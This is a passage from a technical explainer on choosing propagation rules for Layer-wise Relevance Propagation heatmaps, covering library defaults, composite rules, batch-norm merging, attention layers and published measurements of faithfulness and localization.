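In the lower convolutions, the recipe switches to LRP-gamma or LRP-alpha-beta. Samek and colleagues argue that stacked convolutions are so nonlinear that it is hard to identify each pixel's positive or negative effect. They consider it more practical to assign relevance to groups of neighboring pixels, and favoring positive contributions does this. Kohlbrenner and colleagues argue that it makes sense to treat positive and negative contributions separately because convolutional filters respond to local features and pass on only positive activations.

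The first layer gets the z-B rule or the flat rule because its inputs are pixels, which can be negative once engineers have shifted and rescaled them, while LRP-gamma and LRP-alpha-beta are meant for inputs that are zero or positive. *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet*, a tutorial for the Python library Zennit, uses a common rescaling in which red values run from about −2.12 to 2.25 and blue values from −1.80 to 2.64. The z-B rule needs these limits as parameters. The flat rule ignores the pixel values, so shifting them does not affect it.

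The reason for the first layer's rule follows from a known property of the inputs, but the other reasons rest largely on what people saw when they tried the rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues write that the practice had emerged "tacitly", from human observation, and that nobody had yet justified it with measurements.

The recipe also doesn't specify where one rule should stop and the next begin. If the first of VGG-16's 16 layers gets z-B, the other 15 can be divided in 91 ways into a top group with LRP-0, a middle group with LRP-epsilon and a lower group with LRP-gamma. A simpler version, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues call the current best practice, assigns rules by layer type. Fully connected layers get LRP-epsilon or LRP-0, and convolutional layers get LRP-alpha-beta.

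Researchers developed this recipe on image classifiers with many convolutional layers and a few fully connected ones, and it may not suit other networks. Samek and colleagues describe a network that answers questions about computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, such as what material a sphere is made of. Osman and colleagues measured how well different rules worked on this network, and using the z-plus rule throughout its image part did better than a composite of LRP-epsilon and LRP-alpha-beta. The network has only four convolutional layers, with at least seven fully connected layers above them, so the recipe would apply a signed rule to most of its layers. This could explain the result, but so could other differences. For text classifiers, Samek and colleagues report good results with LRP-epsilon.

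For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they advise trying the z-plus rule in every hidden layer first, partly because it has no parameter to set. This is close to the uniform setting that composites were supposed to improve on. They add that users can search for the best combination of rules if the task has an objective measure of quality.

### What the software does if the user does not choose

Most people apply LRP through a software library, and many presumably keep the settings it comes with. The table shows the built-in composites in Zennit and the default rules in two other libraries, Captum for Python and innsight for R. The entries are for a network that begins with a convolution.

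| Library and setting | First layer | Other convolutions | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zennit, EpsilonPlus | z-plus | z-plus | LRP-epsilon |
| Zennit, EpsilonPlusFlat | flat | z-plus | LRP-epsilon |
| Zennit, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | alpha2-beta1 | alpha2-beta1 | LRP-epsilon |
| Zennit, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | flat | alpha2-beta1 | LRP-epsilon |
| Zennit, EpsilonGammaBox | z-B | LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | LRP-epsilon |
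| Captum, default | LRP-epsilon | LRP-epsilon | LRP-epsilon |
| innsight, default | LRP-0 | LRP-0 | LRP-0 |

By default, Captum and innsight use essentially one rule throughout the network instead of a composite. According to Captum's documentation page, *LRP*, users can attach a rule to any layer, and the remaining layers get a predefined one. In the source code, that rule is LRP-epsilon for convolutions, fully connected layers, pooling and batch normalization. With a small ε, the result in a ReLU network is close to gradient times input. The innsight documentation, *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*, gives "simple", the package's name for LRP-0, as the rule for any layer the user does not mention. Someone who runs either library on a deep image classifier with default settings therefore gets the kind of noisy heatmap that led others to adopt composites.

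Zennit requires the user to name a composite, so the choice is at least explicit. Its five built-in composites for LRP treat fully connected layers the same way and differ in the layers below. None of them divides the network into three groups that use LRP-0, LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma, although Zennit's description of the epsilon rule, citing *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, mentions that LRP-0 is most common in upper layers and LRP-epsilon in middle ones. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, which documents a Julia library, gives the same advice. But the example in Julia-XAI's *Assigning LRP Rules to Layers* uses z-plus for all convolutions and LRP-epsilon for all fully connected layers, as Zennit's EpsilonPlus does.

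Zennit's default ε is 0.000001, which absorbs 0.000025% of the relevance at a neuron with a total input of 4. This prevents division by zero but has almost none of the noise-reducing effect that Samek and colleagues give as the reason for using LRP-epsilon. Unless the user raises ε, the fully connected layers in all five composites therefore effectively follow LRP-0.

The Zennit tutorial shows how easily a user can switch composites and change their parameters. It applies two of the composites to a photograph of a lighthouse, and later sets ε to 0.1, which is 100,000 times the default, and γ to 0.5 to demonstrate the options. It gives no reason for preferring any of these values. Its networks have random weights unless the reader loads trained ones, so its pictures cannot show which setting explains a classifier better.

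If a paper reports only "we used LRP", readers can't tell which row of the table it used. Keeping a library's default is also a choice of rule, which the library's developers made without seeing the user's network. Huang, Jamonnak and colleagues (2021), in *A Visual Designer of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Models*, see no obvious way to define a best combination of rules, because what counts as satisfactory depends on the images and the designer's goals.

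### A first measurement

Kohlbrenner and colleagues set out to test whether composites are better by some standard other than appearance. They used photographs in which people had drawn a box around each object, and measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box:

$$\mu = \frac{R_\text{in}}{R_\text{tot}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_\text{tot}}{S_\text{in}}.$$

Here $R_\text{in}$ is the positive relevance inside the box and $R_\text{tot}$ the positive relevance in the whole image, while $S_\text{in}$ and $S_\text{tot}$ are the areas of the box and the image. If a box covers a tenth of the image and holds 30% of the positive relevance, μ is 0.3 and the size-weighted score $\mu_w$ is 3. A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly over the image has a size-weighted score of 1.

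The first test used CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, which often show several kinds of object. Each class present in an image counted separately, which gave about 15,000 measurements. The second test used VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each labeled with one class. In both tests Kohlbrenner and colleagues explained the logit of the correct class, even if the network had predicted another.

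They compared four composites against single rules applied to every layer. All four use a signed rule in the fully connected layers and either z-plus or alpha2-beta1 in the convolutional layers, and two of them use the flat rule in the first layer.

| Setting | VOC, size-weighted | VOC, unweighted | ImageNet, size-weighted | ImageNet, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha2-beta1 and flat | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
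| Composite, z-plus | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, z-plus and flat | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, alpha2-beta1 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| alpha2-beta1 everywhere | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| z-plus everywhere | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
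| PatternAttribution | – | – | 1.591 | 0.698 |
| Even spread | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

The paper's 2020 revision labels two ImageNet rows as alpha2-beta1 everywhere, with size-weighted scores of 1.797 and 1.702. The 2019 version labels the 1.797 row as a composite, so the duplicate label is most likely a misprint. A reader who sees only the revised table might think that a uniform rule beat two of the composites.

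On VOC, all four composites beat every uniform rule by both measures. The z-plus rule comes last among the LRP settings, probably because it highlights every object in the picture and VOC pictures often contain objects of several classes. Changing only the fully connected layers from z-plus to a signed rule raises the size-weighted score from 1.486 to 2.664.

The ImageNet results are much less clear. By the unweighted measure, the best composite puts 71.4% of the positive relevance inside the box, compared with 71.0% for guided backpropagation. The other three composites, at about 69%, do worse than every uniform method except LRP-0. Composites do better on the size-weighted measure, but two of the four beat alpha2-beta1 applied in every layer by only 0.002.

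The two measures differ because small objects dominate the size-weighted average. On that measure, a box covering 5% of the image can score up to 20, while one covering half can score at most 2. Emphasizing small boxes is reasonable because almost any heatmap will do well on an object that fills the frame. For boxes of up to a quarter of the image on ImageNet, the best composite puts 39.7% of the positive relevance inside the box, against 33.2% for alpha2-beta1 in every layer. The composite's advantage therefore seems real for small objects, but it does not extend to the average ImageNet photograph.

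Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than fine-tuning its parameters. The VOC scores support this conclusion. Switching from z-plus everywhere to the matching composite adds 1.18, while switching to alpha2-beta1 everywhere adds only 0.36. On ImageNet the two changes add about the same, 0.095 and 0.093. Changing the parameters within a composite can add more than either. Replacing z-plus with alpha2-beta1 in the composite with a flat first layer adds 0.198.

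The flat rule's effect also depends on the rule used above it. With alpha2-beta1, it raises the size-weighted score in both tests, but with z-plus it lowers the score on VOC and makes no difference on ImageNet. One possible reason is that the measure counts only positive relevance. In the first layer, alpha2-beta1 splits a neuron's relevance into a larger positive part and a negative part, which adds positive relevance wherever the neuron is, including in the background. The flat rule avoids this last split, but z-plus does not make such a split in the first place.

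The same feature of the measure puts LRP-0 at a disadvantage. If a patch of sky has many positive and negative dots whose relevance adds up to zero, the measure counts the positive dots as relevance outside the box and ignores the negative ones. A measure based on net relevance might have ranked LRP-0 higher, at least on noisy heatmaps.

### Should the relevance lie on the object?

The comparison depends on the assumption that a heatmap is better when more of its relevance falls on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe an ideal classifier that recognizes an object from the object alone, and they expect a good explanation of that classifier to mark only the object. They concede that real classifiers may not work this way. Both networks learned to classify objects, not to locate them, and both datasets may contain backgrounds that help predict the class.

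They checked the assumption without using heatmaps. They covered the pixels inside the box with average values from the training images and measured how far the correct class's logit fell, then did the same for the pixels outside the box. For the same covered area, hiding the object lowered the logit more than hiding its surroundings in both networks, and the difference was greatest for small objects. They took this as support for the view that the networks rely mainly on the object.

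This evidence is useful because it does not depend on any propagation rule, and it makes it unlikely that the best-scoring heatmaps usually point to the wrong part of the picture. But even if we know that a network relies "mainly" on the object, we don't know how much of the relevance should lie there. Suppose 70% of a network's score for "sofa" comes from the sofa and 30% from the living room around it. A heatmap with 70% of its relevance on the sofa would be accurate, but one with 95% there would get a higher score because the measure does not penalize putting too much relevance on the object.

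The check also averages over many images, and heatmaps are often most useful for the exceptions. For the classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag, an accurate heatmap would highlight the tag and score badly. A user who chose rules by this check would favor the ones least likely to expose such a shortcut.

In 2016, Samek and colleagues used much the same comparison to find that the background mattered a good deal for chairs and sofas, but they assumed that the rule puts relevance in the right place. Kohlbrenner and colleagues instead assume where the relevance should be and judge the rule by that. Both uses can be reasonable, but the share of relevance inside the box cannot show both that the rule is right and what the network relies on. If users pick a composite because it moves relevance onto objects, they can no longer cite its heatmaps as independent evidence that the network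 relies on objects.

For VOC objects that cover up to a quarter of the image, even the best composite puts only 30.7% of the positive relevance inside the bounding box. An even spread would put 10% there, so the heatmap does favor the object. Some of the positive relevance outside the box may reflect real use of context and some may be error, but this measure does not separate the two.

Faithfulness tests avoid the assumption about objects, because they alter the pixels with the highest relevance and measure how quickly the network's output falls. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) reports such tests on three newer networks, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. Faithfulness was worse when γ was too low or β too high. The γ result agrees with the recipe, since LRP-gamma with a low γ is close to LRP-0. It supports favoring positive contributions,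 but comparing suitable values with extreme ones does not show which value is best.

### How far up to apply the flat rule

Most composites that include the flat rule use it only in the first layer, but a user can extend it to higher layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show three versions for VGG-16, with the flat rule in the first layer, in the first three convolutional layers, and in all thirteen. As more layers use the rule, the heatmap changes from fine local features to a very coarse map of where the object is.

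The heatmap coarsens because each flat layer spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over all its inputs. Suppose, in one dimension, that each neuron has three neighboring inputs. One flat layer splits a relevance of 9 into 3, 3 and 3. A second splits each 3 again, and after adding the overlapping shares, the five pixels below have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Each further layer widens this blur. In VGG-16, one flat layer spreads a neuron's relevance over 3 by 3 pixels. With three flat layers the patch can be up to 10 by 10 pixels, and with all thirteen convolutional layers flat, up to 196 by 196 in a 224 by 224 image. Max-pooling layers make the spread less regular because they send relevance only to the largest input.

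When every convolutional layer uses the flat rule, the fully connected layers determine almost everything about the heatmap. They determine which positions at the top of the convolutional stack get relevance, and the layers below mostly blur it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues liken this approach to class activation mapping, a method that enlarges a coarse grid of class scores to the size of the image. In their example, the heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" differ because the signed rule in the fully connected layers already separates the two classes, but the heatmaps cannot show whether the network used the dog's ears or its fur.

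A coarse heatmap can still suit some purposes. Kohlbrenner and colleagues mention earlier work that extended the flat rule to compare networks with different numbers of layers, where differences in fine texture would have been distracting, and other work that extended it to make heatmaps easier for investigators to read. In the second case, the number of flat layers depends on what the investigators find readable. That number partly determines the size of the highlighted area, so a caption needs to state it.

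## What choices do batch normalization, skip connections and attention add?

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different LRP heatmaps. LRP goes through the layers one at a time, so the result depends on how the layers divide up the calculation. For instance, rescaling a neuron's weights changed how much relevance LRP-epsilon absorbed, although the output stayed the same. Gradient times input gives both networks the same heatmap, because a function's derivative doesn't depend on how the function is computed.

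*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) calls this a lack of implementation invariance. It matters more for newer networks than for the original VGG-16 because the newer ones contain layers that rescale, add or multiply signals. For each of these layers, the user has to choose a rule or rewrite the network to remove the layer.

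### Merging batch normalization

Batch normalization keeps a layer's outputs in a steady range during training by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In a trained network the mean $\mu$ and the variance $v$ are fixed numbers, so the layer only multiplies and shifts its input $z$:

$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = s\,(z - \mu) + b_\text{BN}, \qquad s = \frac{w_\text{BN}}{\sqrt{v + \delta}}.$$

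Here $w_\text{BN}$ and $b_\text{BN}$ are learned, and $\delta$ is a small constant. If $z$ comes from a convolution with weights $w$ and bias $b$, a single convolution can do both steps:

$$w_\text{new} = s\,w, \qquad b_\text{new} = s\,(b - \mu) + b_\text{BN}.$$

Researchers call this kind of rewriting canonization. It does not change the output for any image.

Without merging, relevance reaches the batch normalization layer first, and the user needs a rule for that layer. Suppose the convolution outputs 4, the mean is 3, $s$ is 1 and $b_\text{BN}$ is 0. The layer then outputs 1, which is the sum of 4 from the convolution and a constant −3. LRP-0 with the constant as a bias gives the convolution four times the relevance that arrived and the constant minus three times that relevance. A rule that passes relevance through unchanged gives the convolution the same amount that arrived.

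Merging batch normalization into the convolution can also change which inputs get any relevance. Suppose a convolutional neuron has three inputs of activation 1 and weights 1, 1 and −4, so its output is −2, and batch normalization then multiplies this by −1 to give 2. The merged neuron has weights −1, −1 and 4, and if its relevance is 2, the z-plus rule assigns the inputs 0, 0 and 2. If the layers stay separate and relevance passes through the batch normalization unchanged, z-plus uses the original weights and assigns 1, 1 and 0. The two heatmaps have no highlighted input in common, although the networks compute the same function. LRP-0 assigns −1, −1 and 4 in both cases.

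How to merge batch normalization into a convolution depends on the order of the layers. VGG with batch normalization, ResNet and EfficientNet normalize directly after a convolution, so the formula above applies. Other networks normalize just before a convolution, so the user has to merge the normalization into the convolution that follows. This is awkward if that convolution pads the edges of its input with zeros, because the shift $b_\text{BN} - s\mu$ applies to real positions but not to the padding. In an example by Pahde and colleagues with a filter of 2 by 2 ones and a shift of 1, the merged bias has to be 4 in the interior, 2 along the edges and 1 in the corners, but an ordinary convolution has only one bias per filter.

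DenseNet, in which each block receives the outputs of all earlier blocks, puts a ReLU between the normalization and the convolution. Pahde and colleagues replace the ReLU with an activation that comes before the normalization and cuts off at the input value that the normalization maps to zero. They then merge the normalization into the convolution.

Theoretical work often assumes that batch normalization has already been merged. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, for example, gives bounds for such networks.

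### Does merging improve the heatmaps?

Pahde and colleagues compared heatmaps with and without merging on four pretrained networks, using up to 640 ImageNet photographs from each of 50 randomly chosen classes. To measure faithfulness, they blurred regions of the image in order of relevance and recorded how far the class's output fell on average, so higher scores are better. In the table, the first number is for the original network and the second is for the merged one. Both composites use LRP-epsilon in the fully connected layers.

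| Network | z-plus everywhere | Composite, z-plus | Composite, alpha2-beta1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.33 |

Merging helped DenseNet most. With z-plus throughout, it doubled faithfulness and raised the share of relevance inside the box around the object from 0.53 to 0.73. Without merging, many of DenseNet's heatmaps highlighted small groups of pixels. They looked concise, but the low faithfulness suggests the network did not depend much on those pixels.

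For EfficientNet, merging made alpha2-beta1 clearly worse. The same happened on Pascal VOC, a second set of photographs, where faithfulness fell from 0.18 to 0.11, and from 0.12 to 0.08 for a larger EfficientNet. Pahde and colleagues conclude that alpha2-beta1 is a poor choice for this type of network. But on EfficientNet-B0, it had the lowest faithfulness of the three settings only after merging. Before merging it had the highest, so a user who compared the rules at that stage would have chosen the one that did worst afterwards.

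Merging can also improve one measure while worsening another. For EfficientNet with z-plus throughout, it raised faithfulness from 0.24 to 0.27 but lowered the share of relevance inside the box from 0.79 to 0.72. On ResNet-18, faithfulness was unchanged to two decimal places, while localization improved slightly for all three settings.

Merging is therefore a sensible default for most of these networks, but it is still a choice. The merged and unmerged forms give identical outputs, so testing the network's accuracy cannot show which one is right to explain. Pahde and colleagues note that a user could also merge only some of the layers. When they searched over values of γ, they found that merging changed which value was most faithful in the lower layers.

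### Skip connections and gates

A skip connection adds a block's input to its output. LRP treats the sum as a neuron with two contributions, and the rule chosen for it determines how much relevance bypasses the block. If the skip connection contributes 3 and the block −1, LRP-0 sends 150% of the relevance along the skip connection and −50% into the block. The z-plus rule sends all of it along the skip connection, so the block gets none.

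LRP software can miss the sums in skip connections because an addition in the code is not always defined as a layer. For ResNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet, Pahde and colleagues needed an extra step in Zennit to apply LRP to these additions.

EfficientNet also has gates, which multiply each channel by a factor that the network computes from the current image. Pahde and colleagues give all the relevance to the channel and none to the factor. This is simple and conserves relevance, but the heatmap then doesn't show what in the image determined the factor.

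### Attention

Transformers rely on such products throughout. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an image as a sequence of patches. In an attention layer, each position $j$ receives a weighted sum of value vectors from the other positions:

$$O_j = \sum_i A_{ji} V_i .$$

The network scores each pair of positions by comparing a query vector at $j$ with a key vector at $i$, and a softmax turns the scores into the attention weights $A_{ji}$. A token can therefore affect the output both through the value it supplies and through the attention weights.

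Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022 to hold the attention weights constant. The layer is then linear in the values, and ordinary rules apply. However, a word that only directs attention to another word gets no relevance for doing so.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead sends half the relevance of each product $A_{ji}V_i$ to the attention weight and half to the value. For the earlier product of 2 and 3, this gives 3 and 3, whereas holding the 2 constant gives 0 and 6. The paper justifies the equal split with Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors can change from zero to their actual values. The product stays at zero until the second factor changes, and each factor comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets half. The baseline of zero is debatable for attention weights, since the weights at a position always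 add up to 1 and can't all be zero.

Relevance that reaches the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. With scores $x_i$, weights $s_i$ and incoming relevances $R'_i$, the rule in AttnLRP is

$$R_i = x_i \Big( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \Big).$$

This rule does not conserve relevance. Suppose two scores are 2 and 0, so the softmax weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight. The scores get 0.24 and 0, and the remaining 0.76 goes to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by noting that a softmax outputs equal positive weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output does not come from the scores. Ali and colleagues preferred strict conservation, but Achtibat and colleagues found that most earlier rules enforcing it here can be numerically unstable.

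### Layer normalization

Transformers usually use layer normalization, which computes the mean and standard deviation from the current input. These values change with each input, so the user can't merge the layer as they can a batch normalization layer.

LRP-0 is usually equivalent to gradient times input, but here that would give the inputs almost no total relevance. If all the inputs double, the normalized values stay almost the same, so $f(tx) \approx f(x)$. Differentiating at $t = 1$ gives $\sum_i x_i\, \partial f/\partial x_i \approx 0$. Ali and colleagues solved this by treating the standard deviation as a constant, and Achtibat and colleagues do the same. The division then becomes multiplication by a fixed number, and relevance passes through it unchanged. The drawback is that an input gets no relevance for rescaling the other inputs through the standard deviation.

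Papers that report "LRP" on a transformer may have applied it quite differently. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the fully connected blocks. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues for attributing relevance to token positions as well. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which applies rules to the individual operations that the software records during the forward pass. This should make LRP easier to apply to a new network, but two programs can compute the same function with different operations.

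### How much the attention rules matter

Achtibat and colleagues compared their rules with the method of Ali and colleagues on five tasks. For the first three columns below, they replaced tokens or patches in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. They then measured the area between the two curves. The last two columns give the share of correctly answered questions for which the most relevant token lay in the annotated answer. Higher is better in every column.

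| Setting | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention weights, LRP-epsilon | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Constant attention weights, LRP-gamma | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

On the image classifier ViT-B-16, the rule for attention had little effect on the score. Replacing LRP-epsilon with LRP-gamma in the linear layers raised it by 3.53, while the new attention rules added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues used LRP-gamma only for image transformers because they saw a lot of noise in those heatmaps and none in those for language models. They say users still have to adjust γ to get accurate results.

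In the language models, AttnLRP used LRP-epsilon too, so the differences come from how the two methods treat the nonlinear parts. The difference was largest on Mixtral, which uses an additional softmax to choose among groups of neurons called experts, and only 0.03 on Flan-T5-XL, which has no experts. The results for the question tasks depend on the assumption that the network relied on the annotated answer, and Achtibat and colleagues say this assumption is not entirely accurate. The language models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

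### Habits that do not carry over

ConvNeXt-Tiny is a convolutional image classifier that, like transformers, uses layer normalization, skip connections and GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that lets small negative values through. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri tested it on 200 photographs, holding the standard deviations in layer normalization constant. They found that several practices carried over from ReLU networks were unreliable.

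One choice is to start with the z-plus rule, which Samek and colleagues recommend for unfamiliar ReLU networks. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, z-plus lost a median of 45% of the output. The loss occurred at skip connections where both contributions were negative. If they are −2 and −1, for example, z-plus has no positive contribution to send relevance to. This can't happen at an active ReLU neuron if the bias counts as a contribution, because the total input is positive and so at least one contribution must be too. Gibaru and Nyiri's fallback restores conservation at the skip connection, splitting the relevance two to one in this example.

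People also often use alpha2-beta1 when they want a heatmap to include some negative relevance. With the fallback, this rule conserved the output of ConvNeXt-Tiny, but the total absolute relevance grew to a median of 21 times the output. For an output of 10, that would mean about 110 of positive relevance and 100 of negative relevance. Most of the relevance in the heatmap then cancels out, and readers can learn little from the colors about how the network arrived at a score of 10.

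Users also can't assume that LRP-0 equals gradient times input, since the rank correlation between the two was only 0.12. They differ partly because holding the standard deviations constant changes the result, and partly because of GELU. For a total input of −1, GELU outputs −0.16. LRP-0 uses the ratio of output to input, which is 0.16, while gradient times input uses the derivative, which is −0.08, so the two methods disagree about the sign.

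LRP-0 also did much better on ConvNeXt-Tiny than its reputation suggests. Its faithfulness score was 0.216, the same as for z-plus with the fallback, while gradient times input scored 0.063. On VGG-16, LRP-0 scored barely above a random heatmap by the same measure. The best rule on ConvNeXt-Tiny, at 0.249, was the variant in which α depends on how active the neuron is. These results come from only one network and 200 photographs, but they show that a ranking of rules from VGG-16 may not hold for other networks.

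Choosing rules by layer type doesn't work well for transformers either. Almost all the weights in an image transformer are in fully connected layers, so the usual recipe would apply LRP-epsilon nearly everywhere. A similar setting scored 2.53 on ViT-B-16, compared with 6.06 for LRP-gamma.

The name LRP-gamma can refer to two different rules when activations can be negative. The usual formula strengthens positive weights, but *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* defines the rule with positive contributions. The two versions are the same after a ReLU. In the earlier example with contributions of 3 and −2 from two positive weights, strengthening the weights left the fractions at 3 and −2, but strengthening only the positive contribution changes them to 1.5 and −0.5 at γ = 1. A paper on transformers that reports only the value of γ therefore does not fully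 specify the rule.

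## How much does the heatmap change when only the rules change?

For the same network, photograph and output, one propagation rule can give a heatmap with no negative relevance, while another can give one that is half negative. Gibaru and Nyiri measured such differences on VGG-16 in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. The preprint mainly presents a theory that derives the rules from an entropy principle, but the measurements do not depend on the theory.

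| Rule | Output assigned to biases | Negative relevance | Faithfulness | Relevance on the animal | Rank correlation between two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| z-plus | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| alpha2-beta1 with fallback | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Activity-dependent α | 10% | 0% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn rule | 9% | 0% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
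| Random heatmap | – | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

The fallback in the third row switches to z-plus at neurons whose contributions all have the same sign. Gibaru and Nyiri proposed the next two rules themselves. One gives α a higher value at more active neurons. The other, the Sinkhorn rule, adjusts the relevance on all connections together, in repeated passes, instead of splitting it neuron by neuron. It takes 22 seconds per image, while the others take a quarter of a second or less.

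The first three columns of numbers come from 200 photographs. Every rule conserved the output to about one part in a million, counting the relevance assigned to the biases, so conservation does not distinguish between them. The rules differ in how much of the output reaches the pixels. For a logit of 10, the averages in the table imply that the pixel relevances add up to about 8.4 under z-plus, 6.8 under alpha2-beta1 and 0.8 under LRP-0. The 6.8 is roughly 9.1 of positive relevance minus 2.3 of negative relevance. Under LRP-0, the positive and negative relevances almost cancel.

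Gibaru and Nyiri measured faithfulness by dividing each photograph into 196 square patches and blurring them in order of summed relevance, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. The score is the area between the two output curves.

For the next column, they used 200 pictures of cats and dogs with the animals outlined, and measured what share of the absolute relevance fell on the animal. The animals filled 58% of the image on average, so a random heatmap scores 0.577. Against that baseline, the difference between 0.816 and 0.855 looks more substantial than it would on a scale starting at zero.

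The last column compares heatmaps for the predicted class and the runner-up on another 50 photographs. A value of 1 means the pixels have the same order of absolute relevance for both classes. All rules except LRP-0 round to 1.00, because the choice of class affects them only at the output layer.

This is a new preprint with small samples, and its authors have their own new rules to promote. But on VGG-16, none of those rules scored higher than alpha2-beta1 on either faithfulness or localization, so there is little sign that the authors designed the comparison to favor their own rules.

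### Sign, ranking and smoothness

Changing the rule can alter the sign of a feature's relevance, the ranking of the features, or the smoothness of the heatmap, and each of these changes matters for different claims.

Claims about evidence against a class depend on the sign of the relevance. In the table, z-plus and alpha2-beta1 have the same faithfulness, and the average difference in faithfulness on the same photographs was 0.000, with an uncertainty of 0.003. But a z-plus heatmap contains no negative relevance, while a fifth of the relevance in an alpha2-beta1 heatmap is negative. Someone could therefore use an alpha2-beta1 heatmap, but not a z-plus heatmap, to support a claim that the background counted against the class.

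The faithfulness test gives only limited evidence about whether the negative relevance marks real counterevidence. When the test starts with the least relevant patches, it blurs those with the most negative relevance first. If alpha2-beta1 had found counterevidence that z-plus missed, blurring it should have kept the output higher and improved the score. The two rules tied, which suggests that the negative relevance didn't help, at least at the scale of whole patches.

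Changing only the rule in the top layers can reverse the sign of an object's relevance. Huang and colleagues apply LRP to VGG-16's output for a photograph of a barn by a lake with horses, which the network misclassifies as oxen. Their composite uses LRP-gamma in the lower layers and LRP-epsilon in the middle. If the top layers also use LRP-gamma, the heatmap for "barn" highlights both the barn and the horses. With LRP-0 at the top, the horses get negative relevance for "barn" and positive relevance for "ox". This is a single picture, chosen to demonstrate a design tool, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

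Claims that a network relied more on one part of an image than on another depend on the ranking of pixels by relevance. The Sinkhorn rule's heatmaps have a rank correlation of 0.82 with those of z-plus, but switching from z-plus to Sinkhorn lowers faithfulness from 0.431 to 0.329 and localization most of the way to the random score. Even with a high correlation over 50,000 pixels, the rankings can differ in important ways among the most relevant ones.

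Gibaru and Nyiri also tested this more directly on ConvNeXt-Tiny. They kept only the 10% of pixels with the largest absolute relevance and replaced the rest with a blurred copy of the photograph. When z-plus with the fallback chose the pixels, the network still gave the correct class for 41% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly. The activity-dependent rule raised this to 47%. Scaling the activity differently, a detail few readers of a heatmap would ask about, raised it to 53%, a gain of about ten of the 173 photographs.

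Rankings of large regions can be more stable. In the pictures of cats and dogs, the head typically received 51% of the pixel relevance under z-plus and 46% under the activity-dependent rule. Per unit of area, the head received 2.5 and 2.1 times as much as the body, respectively. So the claim that the head counted for more than the body holds under both rules, but the size of the difference depends on the rule. The two rules are similar, and neither produces negative relevance here, so LRP-0 might not give the same ranking.

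Smoothness affects claims about fine detail, such as whether a network used an outline or a particular texture, and claims that one network focuses on fewer features than another. LRP-0 heatmaps on VGG-16 alternate between positive and negative from pixel to pixel, so a single red dot is weak evidence of what the network used. Huang and colleagues compare rules on ResNet-34, using a photograph of a glass of wine next to a plastic bag. Replacing LRP-epsilon with LRP-gamma removes most of the negative relevance and makes the edges of both objects clearer. With α = 3 and β = 2, more of the small details disappear. If a paper showed only one of these heatmaps, readers might attribute its sharp edges or missing details to the network rather than the rule.

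A smooth heatmap is usually also more stable when the input changes slightly. In Gibaru and Nyiri's test, tiny noise changed the LRP-0 heatmap by 1.5% and the others by about 0.1% or less. The noise hardly changed the logit, but it switched 176 of VGG-16's 13.6 million ReLU neurons on or off and changed which input was largest in 2,785 max-pooling windows. Even the 1.5% change is small compared with the effect of choosing another rule.

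### Tests with a known answer

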